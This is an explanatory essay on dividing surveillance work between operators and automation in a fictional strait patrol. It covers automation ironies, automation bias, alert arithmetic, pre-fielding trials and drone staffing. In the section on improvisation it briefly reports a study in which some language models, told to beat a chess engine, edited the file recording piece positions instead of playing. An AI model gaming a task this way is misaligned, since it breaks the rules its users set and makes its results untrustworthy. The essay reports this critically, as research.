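Some work is dull for people but hard for machines. Each time a patrol aircraft lands, for example, a technician has to wash off the salt and check behind the panels for corrosion. The technician finds the job monotonous, but dirt, damage and loose fittings are never in quite the same place. People adjust to these differences almost without noticing, so a task can feel far more uniform than it is. A designer who considers only whether the work is boring will underestimate the cost of a machine that can reach, feel and scrape.

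An opponent can also exploit repetition. Suppose the patrol software clears every fishing boat with a known registration. Once the enemy discovers this, it will give a minelayer a fishing boat's registration. Network attackers have the same incentive to make their traffic look ordinary. A rule that works very well on last year's vessels may fail against people who have studied it, and testing the rule on past cases will not reveal the weakness.

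Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, recommends giving machines repetitive military tasks "in relatively structured environments". He warns that such machines are brittle and fail, often badly, outside their programmed limits, though he allows that major advances in methods such as neural networks could change this. Those advances have come, and systems now cope with far more variety than in 2015, but they can still be wrong about a situation unlike any their makers tested.

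Rare and costly exceptions cause trouble even when a machine is much more accurate overall. Suppose the software wrongly flags one ordinary vessel in 1,000 and a person one in 100. The software, however, misses 20 per cent of the vessels that matter and the person 10 per cent. The results per day would be:

| | Wasted trips | Missed vessels that matter | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
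| Person | 10.0 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

The person makes about seven times as many errors as the machine but misses half as many of the vessels the patrol is looking for. The person is the better choice if one miss does more than about 45 times the harm of one wasted trip. This assumes that the 10 per cent figure holds for the whole watch, which the vigilance studies make doubtful. That favours sharing the identification of vessels between the person and the machine, provided that the operator who takes the uncertain ones is rested.

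Flying provides examples of such exceptions. In 2009 a US Airways jet lost power after taking off from New York. The captain decided to land on the Hudson River rather than try for an airport, while the aircraft's computers trimmed it and calculated the best gliding speed. Cummings contrasts this with the loss of an Air France jet the same year, when ice caused the speed sensors to give false readings. She attributes the crash to pilot error and argues that the pilots lacked the experience to handle the uncertainty. Routine flying was easy to automate in both aircraft, but the crews differed in how well they coped when the routine ended.

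People often gain that experience through repetitive work. Fitts warned in 1951 that pilots who relied on the automatic pilot or automatic landing equipment could lose some of their skill at flying by hand. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same effect in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a study of doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the software, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

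The strait patrol could keep its operators in practice by giving them some routine vessels to identify unaided. At a minute each, 30 a day would take half an hour. The software is better at identifying routine vessels, so this would be inefficient judged on that task alone, but it would keep operators able to recognise a ferry when the software fails.

### The list in 2026

People's opinion of the list had shifted well before the latest AI systems. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries to judge the list's eleven statements again. The respondents thought that machines had overtaken people in detection, perception and long-term memory, but the survey did not test any machine. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a textbook, calls the list "obviously out of date" but notes that experts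 have not agreed on a replacement, perhaps because sensors and computers keep improving.

Machines still lead in speed, force, routine work and doing many things at once. The other two machine advantages on the 1951 list, erasing stored information and deduction, now depend on the type of machine. An ordinary program erases a stored number completely, but a language model, which learns from huge amounts of text, cannot easily forget one document it was trained on. In July 2025 an AI system from Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by writing out proofs. Yet a language model can make mistakes in long arithmetic that a pocket calculator always gets right. A designer who wants the reliability that the list credits to machines may still need a conventional program.

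Instruments are now clearly better than the eye and ear at detecting faint signals. Some detectors register single particles of light, and a heat-sensing camera on a patrol aircraft can show a boat in complete darkness.

Machines now match or beat people at many well-defined recognition tasks. One large trial resembles the strait patrol because it also involved finding rare targets among many ordinary cases. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two ways of reading breast X-rays. In one group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, software scored each examination for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. Screening with the software detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced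 the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. A radiologist still looked at every examination, so the trial supports this division of work but does not show that the software could work alone.

**Improvisation.** Fitts held that a machine would attempt only as many kinds of solution as its designer had planned for, which is no longer true. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess program. Some of the models edited the file that recorded the positions of the pieces instead of playing better. Flexibility is therefore not always an advantage, since a machine that can invent methods can also invent ones its users would have forbidden. People probably keep a clearer lead in improvisation that also requires manual work, such as repairing an aircraft with whatever parts are in the hangar.

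**Long-term memory.** Computers overtook people in storage long ago. The 1951 statement also covered recalling the relevant fact at the right moment, and search software and language models now do much of this. A typical error of language models is to produce a plausible fact that appears in no record, so an operator who asks whether a certain boat has visited the strait before should be able to open the original log entry.

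**Inductive reasoning.** In 1951 nobody had built a machine that could draw general principles from masses of data. Machine learning now comes close. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put into service a forecasting system trained on decades of weather records, and reported that it beat the centre's physics-based model on many measures. The system does not produce a law that a meteorologist can read and check, so people still have to judge when to trust it.

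The psychologists of 1951 defined judgment as the use of past experience in a similar but not identical situation. By that definition, people have lost much of their lead over machines. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues tested an AI system on 304 difficult published medical cases in which the solver had to ask questions and order tests. The system's most accurate version diagnosed 85.5 per cent of the cases correctly, while experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the gap would be smaller in a real clinic.

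Judgment can also mean deciding how much risk to a fishing crew is acceptable in order to stop a minelayer. This decision has no correct answer against which researchers could score a person or a machine, as they can with a diagnosis. People remain responsible for it however accurately a machine recognises boats.

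## Checking the job that is left to the person

Once a machine has taken over the tedious work, the operator has a different job, and designers need to check that a person can do it. If software looks at all 1,000 vessels a day, the patrol operator watches the software and steps in when it fails. In some ways this is harder than scanning video for eight hours, even though it sounds easier.

### The ironies of automation

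*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the control of industrial plants. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expect. Designers automate a process partly to get rid of problems with its human operator, but can make those problems worse.

Her argument begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates everything possible. The operator's remaining work usually includes monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

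Taking over from the machine requires practice that the operator no longer gets. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a beginner. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether an odd reading comes from a plant fault or from their own clumsy correction.

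Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. In the strait, the first people to use the software might have spent years telling boats apart by eye, but their successors would have learned the job from the software.

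An operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. People also take over mostly when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

An operator's attention declines over hours of watching a screen, an effect called the vigilance decrement, so designers add an alarm. Someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More seriously, armed forces install software because it decides faster or better than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. The operator cannot repeat the software's work in time and can judge only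 whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge called the job left to the person "very boring but very responsible". At one plant she knew, managers had to be there on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

Bainbridge suggested several remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because one that quietly compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can control it. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. An aircraft cannot stop, but it could fly a safe circuit while the operator works out what is wrong. For failures that leave only seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the system.

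Her final irony is that operators of the most successful automatic systems may need the most training, because they are rarely needed and so get the least practice. A force that expects a reliable system to cut its training costs may find that they rise instead.

Bainbridge relied on reasoning and the small studies available at the time, but her argument has lasted. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews three fields and concludes that the ironies remain even though technology has become faster and more reliable. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the idea, arguing that training, procedures and design can also enlarge the problems engineers use them to solve. Bainbridge had noticed one such case, in which organisations train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence that the instructions lack.

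### The substitution argument

The procedure for allocating functions seems to assume that a machine can replace a person at one task while everything else stays the same. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject this assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the format of the Fitts list and its descendants. They argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a list of who does what leaves out the main effects of automation. They would rather ask how to make people and machines work well together.

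In the strait patrol, such a tally could miss both the knowledge the operator loses and the tasks the operator gains. An operator who looks at every vessel also learns when the ferries run and where the fishing fleet gathers. If a detector passes on only suspicious vessels, the operator gradually loses this background knowledge, which is needed to recognize an unusual boat. The operator also acquires tasks that nobody listed, such as explaining to the supervisor why an alert went unanswered, or noticing that the detector has sent no alerts for too long.

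Sometimes the new tasks add more work than the machine saves. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse. The operators still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to their workload.

The obvious reply to Dekker and Woods, similar to de Winter and Dodou's reply to Jordan, is that designers must still decide who does what. Good coordination also depends on a clear division of work. Bainbridge cites research showing that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they have the same problems as a human team with unclear responsibilities.

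The reply is right about the need to decide, but that need does not justify assuming that the rest of the job stays the same. An allocation is better understood as a prediction about how people will work with the machine, and designers can test it.

### What happens when the automation fails

Eighteen experiments from 1990 onwards each compared at least two degrees of automation. Most had students do simulated tasks, such as process control or flying. Their results are easiest to combine as rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. The correlation is positive if a measure tended to rise with the degree of automation and negative if it tended to fall.

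| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as the operator felt it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it was working but hurt when it stopped. The results for workload were weak and inconsistent, and in two experiments people felt their workload increase with more automation.

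The trade-off was strongest in six experiments that compared machines that only gathered and analysed information with machines that also chose what to do. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Choosing actions themselves seems to keep people familiar enough with the situation to take over. For the patrol, this favours software that finds and describes a suspicious boat but leaves the operator to decide whether to follow it.

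The evidence comes from only six experiments, and not all of them measured what happened after a breakdown. Ranking also discards the size of each effect, so a designer cannot tell from a correlation of −0.34 how many more mistakes to expect. Jamieson and Skraaning, who looked separately at the results from complex work settings, question whether the ranking method can support conclusions about performance, workload or situation awareness at all.

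Not every form of partial automation has the same effect. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) write that some earlier studies found partly automated driving left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found their workload was similar to that of manual driving.

*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) reports an experiment that compared manual control, full automation and a divided arrangement in which the computer located and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under the divided arrangement than under full automation. The paper therefore recommends leaving weapon release to pilots for performance reasons, apart from any moral or legal ones.

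### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice. On the patrol, an operator makes an error of omission by ignoring a minelayer because the software did not flag it, and an error of commission by sending a patrol boat after a ferry because the software labelled it a minelayer.

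People can also reject a machine's advice when they should accept it, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example. By its account, the American warship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, labelled as coming from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this bias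 levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course on AI could therefore leave operators more trusting than they should be.

The researchers collected those answers from civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Each participant judged ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds for each.

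The cadets changed their answers after 6.5 per cent of judgements and the civilians after 11.6 per cent. Both rates are about twice as high in the article's summary statistics, but the gap between the groups is similar. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The civilians' rates were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to bias and suggest that military education may help.

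Civilians may have changed their answers more often because many were guessing and had nothing to lose by taking advice. In practice rounds, they identified only 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, little better than chance, compared with 77 per cent for cadets. The cadets' greater response to being told that an adviser had been thoroughly tested is stronger evidence of sound judgement. However, the experiment randomised whether advice was right or wrong, so the "thoroughly tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The result shows that cadets listened to a claim about reliability, but not that they could detect unreliable advice for themselves, which is what a force needs to know about its operators.

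### Does a person improve the machine's result?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to lose ground on tasks that involved making decisions and did better on tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two helped when people alone were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI alone was better. A likely reason is that the weaker party cannot reliably tell when to overrule the stronger one.

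The AI systems in those experiments date from 2023 or earlier. Newer evidence comes from scientific reviewing, where AI systems now write detailed criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4 per cent of the time when both were human, 5.1 per cent when one was human and the other AI, and 20.9 per cent when both were AI.

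AI reviewers repeated one another far more than they repeated people. Three of them together covered 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46.3 per cent of the panel's specific criticisms. The scientists judged that 81.8 per cent of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. If the same pattern holds for detecting boats, a person checking the patrol's detector would catch more of its mistakes than a second, similar detector would. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it for surveillance video.

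*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports what authors and reviewers thought of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. It found that 53.9 per cent considered the reviews useful, but 49.4 per cent thought they had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8 per cent said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. These opinions do not show whether the AI reviews led the conference to accept better papers.

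### When review is the job that remains

Software companies provide a large, measured example of people left to check a machine's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main code.

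The company reached its target after ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. About 90 per cent of the pull requests were labelled as written by AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

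A rough calculation suggests that reviewers did not become lazy, despite these percentages. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. Reviewers commented on 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers by the end, so each commented on slightly more pull requests than before, but careful review did not keep up with the volume. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

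The effect on quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they caution that their measures miss many defects and problems that appear only later. The company's target counted completed pull requests, so it measured the increase in output but not the reduced review.

A force could make the same mistake if it recorded only that an operator approved every attack, because its figures would look perfect however little time the operator had. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes may pass without human review. The patrol would need to decide, before the queue becomes too long to handle, which vessels the software may clear alone.

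### What 22 alerts a day do to the watcher

Suppose the force buys a detector that catches 95 per cent of the vessels that matter and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It is more sensitive than the software in the earlier comparison with a person, but it raises more false alarms. On an average day:

- real alerts = 0.95 × 2 = 1.9
- false alerts = 0.02 × 998 ≈ 20
- share of alerts that are real = 1.9 / 21.9 ≈ 8.7 per cent

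So few vessels matter that about 21 of every 23 alerts are false, even though both of the detector's percentages sound good. An eight-hour watch brings about seven alerts. If real alerts arrive at random, as assumed earlier, about 53 per cent of watches will have only false alerts.

An alert raises the chance that a vessel matters from one in 500 to about one in 12, so flagged vessels deserve far more attention than the rest. But most alerts are still false alarms, and a watcher soon learns this and may start dismissing them after a glance.

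A watcher who has too little trust in the detector's alerts may also learn to rely on it too heavily when it raises none. Only about one in 9,800 unflagged vessels matters, so checking them almost never turns up anything. But a watcher who has stopped checking will miss the rare one that does matter.

The next table compares four arrangements, assuming that a watcher who properly examines each alert recognises 90 per cent of the real ones and dismisses 95 per cent of the false ones, and that the watcher's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. The person working alone is rested and performs as in the earlier comparison.

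| Arrangement | Missed vessels that matter, per day | Wasted trips per day |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.2 | 10 |
| Detector alone, with a patrol boat sent to every alert | 0.1 | 20 |
| Detector, and a watcher who examines every alert | 0.3 | 1 |
| Detector, and a watcher who examines half the alerts at random and ignores the rest | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Even with the careful watcher, the patrol misses more vessels than it would with the detector alone, because it now acts only if both recognise the vessel. In return, the force avoids 19 wasted trips a day. This arrangement is best if a miss does less than about 100 times the harm of a wasted trip. If a miss does more harm than that, sending a boat to every alert is better, provided the force has enough boats.

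The watcher who no longer trusts the alerts misses more than half of the vessels that matter. This arrangement also has the fewest wasted trips, so a commander who looked only at wasted trips would think it was working best.

Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alerts but make it miss more of the vessels that matter. If engineers keep the detector's sensitivity (*d′*) at about 3.7 but cut wrong flags to 0.2 per cent of ordinary vessels, false alerts fall from 20 a day to two. The detector then catches only about 79 per cent of the vessels that matter, and misses one every two or three days instead of every ten. A better sensor could improve both figures. A cheaper measure is to tell watchers how each alert turned out, so that they see the occasional real one among the false ones.

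### A test before fielding

A force cannot predict how its own operators will behave from these assumed figures, so it should run a trial before putting the system into service. The trial should use the intended operators, the planned watch length and recorded traffic from the strait. It should cover both busy and quiet periods, because people's reliance on a machine can change with their workload. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that people let a computer assign most of the tasks when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

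The force can run the same traffic past one group of operators without the detector, the detector alone, and another group of operators using the detector. It can then see whether the team does better than the operators or the detector alone. Comparing the team only with operators working alone would miss cases where operators make a good detector worse.

**The check should include deliberate failures.** Some should be obvious, such as a frozen picture. Others should be hard to notice, such as a detector that gives no alert for a minelayer, labels a ferry as hostile or gradually loses sensitivity. The operators should first have a long period in which everything works, because a one-day demonstration full of faults would keep them alert and make the arrangement look safer than it is. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier findings that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently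 accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies.

Only the first failure is a real surprise to an operator, so testing many operators once each is more informative than testing a few repeatedly. If 40 operators each meet one silent failure and 30 notice it, the estimated detection rate is 75 per cent, give or take about 13 percentage points. A force with only four aircraft may have to borrow operators from other units to test 40.

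Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting the system. Deliberate failures therefore belong in the trial and on the simulator, not in daily service. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so passing the trial shows only that operators can handle the kinds of failure the trial's designers thought of.

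The force should record how many failures operators notice, how long they take to notice them and how long they then need to take the right action. The slowest cases matter more than the average. If a fast boat crosses the camera's view in ten minutes and one operator in ten needs fifteen minutes to take over, that operator will act too late, even if the average takeover time is four minutes.

The force should also sort each response to the detector's advice into the four outcomes that Kahn and colleagues use: following right advice, following wrong advice, rejecting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. An operator who accepts all advice will score well as long as the detector is usually right, so the force needs a separate count of responses to wrong advice.

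The force should fix the pass marks before the trial begins, while nobody yet has a result to defend. Some results should reopen the allocation:

| Result | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| The team does more harm through misses and wasted trips than the person or the detector alone | Give the function to whichever did better, unless law or policy requires a person |
| Operators seldom notice silent failures | Add an independent check on the detector, or give operators some unflagged vessels to examine |
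| Takeover takes longer than the situation allows | Automate the first response, change the mission or drop the function |
| Operators accept wrong advice almost as often as right advice | Show them the evidence before the recommendation, and stop counting their approval as a safeguard |
| Operators dismiss real alerts | Reduce false alerts, or provide enough people to examine them all |

The trial result applies only to the system and workload that the force tested. If a software update doubles the number of alerts, or the force assigns one operator to two aircraft instead of one, the operator's job has changed and the force should run the trial again.

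## Counting the people an unmanned system needs

Once a trial has shown how much work one operator can handle, the force planner must determine how many operators the patrol needs and where to find them. The US Air Force found that the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, needed more than a few people even though nobody was aboard. Its vice chief of staff, General William Fraser, said such systems are unmanned in name only, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*.

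### Why armed forces want fewer people

Cost is the usual argument for giving machines more autonomy. Galdorisi (2017), in *Designing Unmanned Systems for Military Use*, pointed out that US spending on military personnel rose from $74 billion in 2001 to $159 billion in 2012. He called personnel the largest cost of a military system over its life, and wanted enough autonomy for one sailor to control several vehicles.

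American consumer prices rose by about 30 per cent over the same years, so the real increase was nearer 65 per cent than 115, and the country was fighting two wars at the time. Galdorisi also quoted a forecast that personnel would grow from 23.9 per cent of the defence budget in 2016 to 25.5 per cent by 2021. In its request for fiscal year 2025, the Defense Department asked for about $182 billion for military personnel, or roughly 21 per cent of the total. The share is lower, even though the dollar amount is larger than ever, because other spending has grown faster.

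A force may also have the money for posts but not the people to fill them. *Air Force Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Aircrew Staffing and Support* (2020), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, found that in September 2019 the Air Force had 1,320 drone pilots for 1,652 authorised posts, and 919 sensor operators, who work the cameras and other sensors, for 1,277 posts. Pilots could earn a bonus of up to $35,000 for staying, and officials worried that private companies would hire the sensor operators away.

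A lack of instructors made the shortage harder to fix. The Air Force had based its estimate of how many instructors it needed on a 49-day course, but the course had since grown to 83 days, and the main school could not fill even its existing instructor posts. An earlier audit, GAO's *Air Force* (2014), describes how the service had moved instructors from teaching to flying missions. This put more aircraft over the battlefield immediately but meant fewer new pilots later.

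The third pressure is danger. The Cipher Brief reports in an opinion article that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week. The operators controlled their drones remotely but still worked within reach of Russian drones.

A planner should ask which of these pressures a new machine is meant to relieve. Moving an operator from a trench to a distant city removes most of the danger but doesn't reduce the number of posts to fill. Replacing a pilot with a cheaper operator saves money, but the force still has to recruit someone.

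### The autonomy paradox

Armed Forces Journal used the term "autonomy paradox" for the finding that systems designed to reduce the need for operators require more people to support them. Galdorisi quotes two explanations from a US Marine officer who had worked with ground robots in Afghanistan. The first is that armed forces had bought the machines mainly to reduce risk, so nobody had designed them to save labour. The second is that armed forces had added the machines to crewed systems instead of replacing crewed systems with them, so each machine needed staff in addition to the existing staff.

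Suppose a crewed patrol aircraft watched the strait before the drones arrived, and the force keeps it because it can also drop a life raft. The drones may be well worth buying, but the planner now has to find crews for both them and the aircraft.

Growing demand matters at least as much as either explanation. The Air Force kept one drone patrol in the air in 2001 and 65 in 2013, according to GAO's 2014 audit. Commanders who had seen live video from above wanted more of it. The Joint Staff, which settles disputes between commanders and the services, sometimes overruled the Air Force when it refused requests because it was short of crews. Using fewer people on each patrol would not have reduced the total number needed if commanders had used the savings to ask for more patrols.

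The Journal also cites the roboticist Robin Murphy, who had studied search-and-rescue robots. She warns that any robot put to use will be less autonomous than intended, and that this creates or worsens a shortage of ways to coordinate it with people. A planner who staffs the patrol for the advertised level of autonomy would therefore start with too few people.

The paradox combines two claims. The total number of people working on unmanned aircraft certainly grew, but it is much less certain that an hour of watching takes more people with an unmanned aircraft than with a crewed one. Norton (2016), in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, a study for the Pentagon, suggests thinking of a patrol's 10 pilots and 10 sensor operators as one crew of 20. An AC-130H gunship carries 14 people and a JSTARS radar aircraft between 21 and 34, but neither stays up around the clock.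 By that measure, the drone seems to need fewer people for each hour of watching. However, the comparison leaves out mechanics and analysts on both sides, and analysts have to study the video whether or not the aircraft has a pilot aboard.

### The staff behind one patrol

The US Air Force counts staff per combat air patrol, meaning one aircraft kept in the air around the clock. *Apples and Oranges*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts the figure at about 170 people for a Predator or Reaper. Elsewhere, the magazine cites an Air Force release that gives roughly 180. The staff come from more than 30 career fields, including weather forecasting, according to Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*.

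The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) breaks a 24-hour patrol down by job. Its total is higher than the official ones and it names no source, so the proportions are more useful than the exact numbers:

| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Video analysis | 30 |
| Weapons and tactics | 16 |
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
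| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
| Total | 212 |

Pilots make up less than 7 per cent of the total. Four of the 14 pilots, and four of the sensor operators, only launch and land the aircraft, from a base near the area it watches. The other pilots and sensor operators control it by satellite from a ground station elsewhere. This arrangement, which the Air Force calls remote split operations, keeps most of the crew out of the war zone and lets the same pilots switch to another region without moving. But it also requires two separately staffed crews for each flight.

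A 2008 Air Force study arrived at a ratio of ten pilots for each pilot's seat. Norton explains that this ratio has to cover leave, days off, administrative work and professional education as well as flying. For the Global Hawk, a larger aircraft that flies higher, the ratio was 15 to 1.

GAO found that even 10 pilots per patrol was probably too low, because the 2008 study had left out launching and landing, flight-safety evaluations and other tasks. Units had been working with between 7 and 8.5 pilots per patrol, and at times with 6. To fill one seat for all 168 hours of a week, each pilot must spend an average of 16.8 hours at the controls if there are 10 pilots, and 28 hours if there are 6. The extra hours came out of training and professional development, where the harm takes longer to appear.

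The ratio of 10 pilots per patrol also covers only the pilots who fly patrols. It would give 650 pilots for 65 patrols, but the Air Force calculated that it needed between 1,600 and 1,650, or about 25 per patrol, once it counted commanders, headquarters staff and other support posts.

Other services organise the work differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Norton describes an Army company with about 128 people, 31 of them maintainers, and 10 to 12 Gray Eagles, close relatives of the Predator. The Gray Eagle takes off and lands automatically, which reduces the launch crew. The company flies as many missions as its commander needs and its crews can manage, rather than keeping a fixed number of aircraft in the air all the time, so dividing 128 by 12 would not give the number of people needed for a continuous patrol.

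### Staffing the strait

We assume that the fictional patrol keeps all four aircraft in the air day and night, with spare aircraft on the ground to relieve them. Each aircraft in the air has the three crew members that Clausen describes: a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator, who passes information between the crew and everyone outside it. We also assume that each person spends 35 hours a week at a console.

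- seats = 4 aircraft × 3 = 12
- console hours per week = 12 × 168 = 2,016
- staff = 2,016 / 35 = 57.6, or about 58 people

Each seat therefore needs 4.8 people. This is less than half the Air Force's ratio, because 35 hours at the console every week allows almost no time for leave, illness or training. The figure of 58 is a minimum, and at 10 people per seat the force would need 120.

It also leaves out everyone who is not at one of the 12 consoles. At 170 people per patrol, four American patrols would need about 680, though patrols flown from the same base could share some mechanics and commanders.

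### How many aircraft one person can handle

The obvious way to reduce staffing is to give each pilot more than one aircraft. Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can handle at once, and engineers estimate it from two times. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to a machine before it can carry on alone. Neglect time is how long it then performs acceptably without attention.

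Suppose a patrol aircraft needs 3 minutes of the pilot's time and then flies by itself for 12. During those 12 minutes the pilot can deal with 12 / 3 = 4 other aircraft before the first one needs attention again. Adding the first aircraft gives the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 12 / 3 + 1 = 5

Five aircraft is an upper limit. At that number the pilot is always busy, and a single request that takes longer than expected delays all the others. With three aircraft the pilot is busy for 9 minutes out of every 15 and has some time to handle surprises.

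The simple formula also assumes that the pilot can turn from one aircraft to the next instantly. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle may wait while the operator makes a decision, while it stands in a queue behind others, or because the operator has lost track of what is happening and hasn't noticed that it needs help. If these delays add 3 minutes to each interaction, the estimate becomes:

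fan-out = 12 / (3 + 3) + 1 = 3

Three minutes of waiting reduces the number of aircraft the pilot can handle from five to three. It may be cheaper to shorten the wait than to make the aircraft more autonomous, for instance with a display that shows at a glance what each aircraft has done since the pilot last looked.

Both times depend on what the aircraft is doing. Over empty water, it might fly for an hour unattended. If it is following a boat that keeps changing course, it might need 10 minutes of attention for every 2 it can manage alone. That gives a fan-out of 2 / 10 + 1 = 1.2 before counting any waiting time, so the pilot could handle only one aircraft. Busy periods are also likely to affect several aircraft at once, since the fishing boats all leave port on the same tide. A planner who uses the fan-out from a quiet day will have too few pilots during these periods, when the patrol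 matters most.

### What one pilot for four aircraft would save

If one pilot could fly all four aircraft, the patrol would need one pilot's seat instead of four. The sensor operators and coordinators would stay, so the number of seats would fall from 12 to 9:

- staff = 9 × 168 / 35 = 43.2, or about 43 people

The force would cut its pilots by three-quarters and its crew by one quarter. Even that requires a fan-out of 4, which is higher than the figures above give. The force would have to reduce waiting from 3 minutes to 1 to reach it, since 12 / (3 + 1) + 1 = 4. Otherwise it needs two pilots on duty, 10 seats and 48 people.

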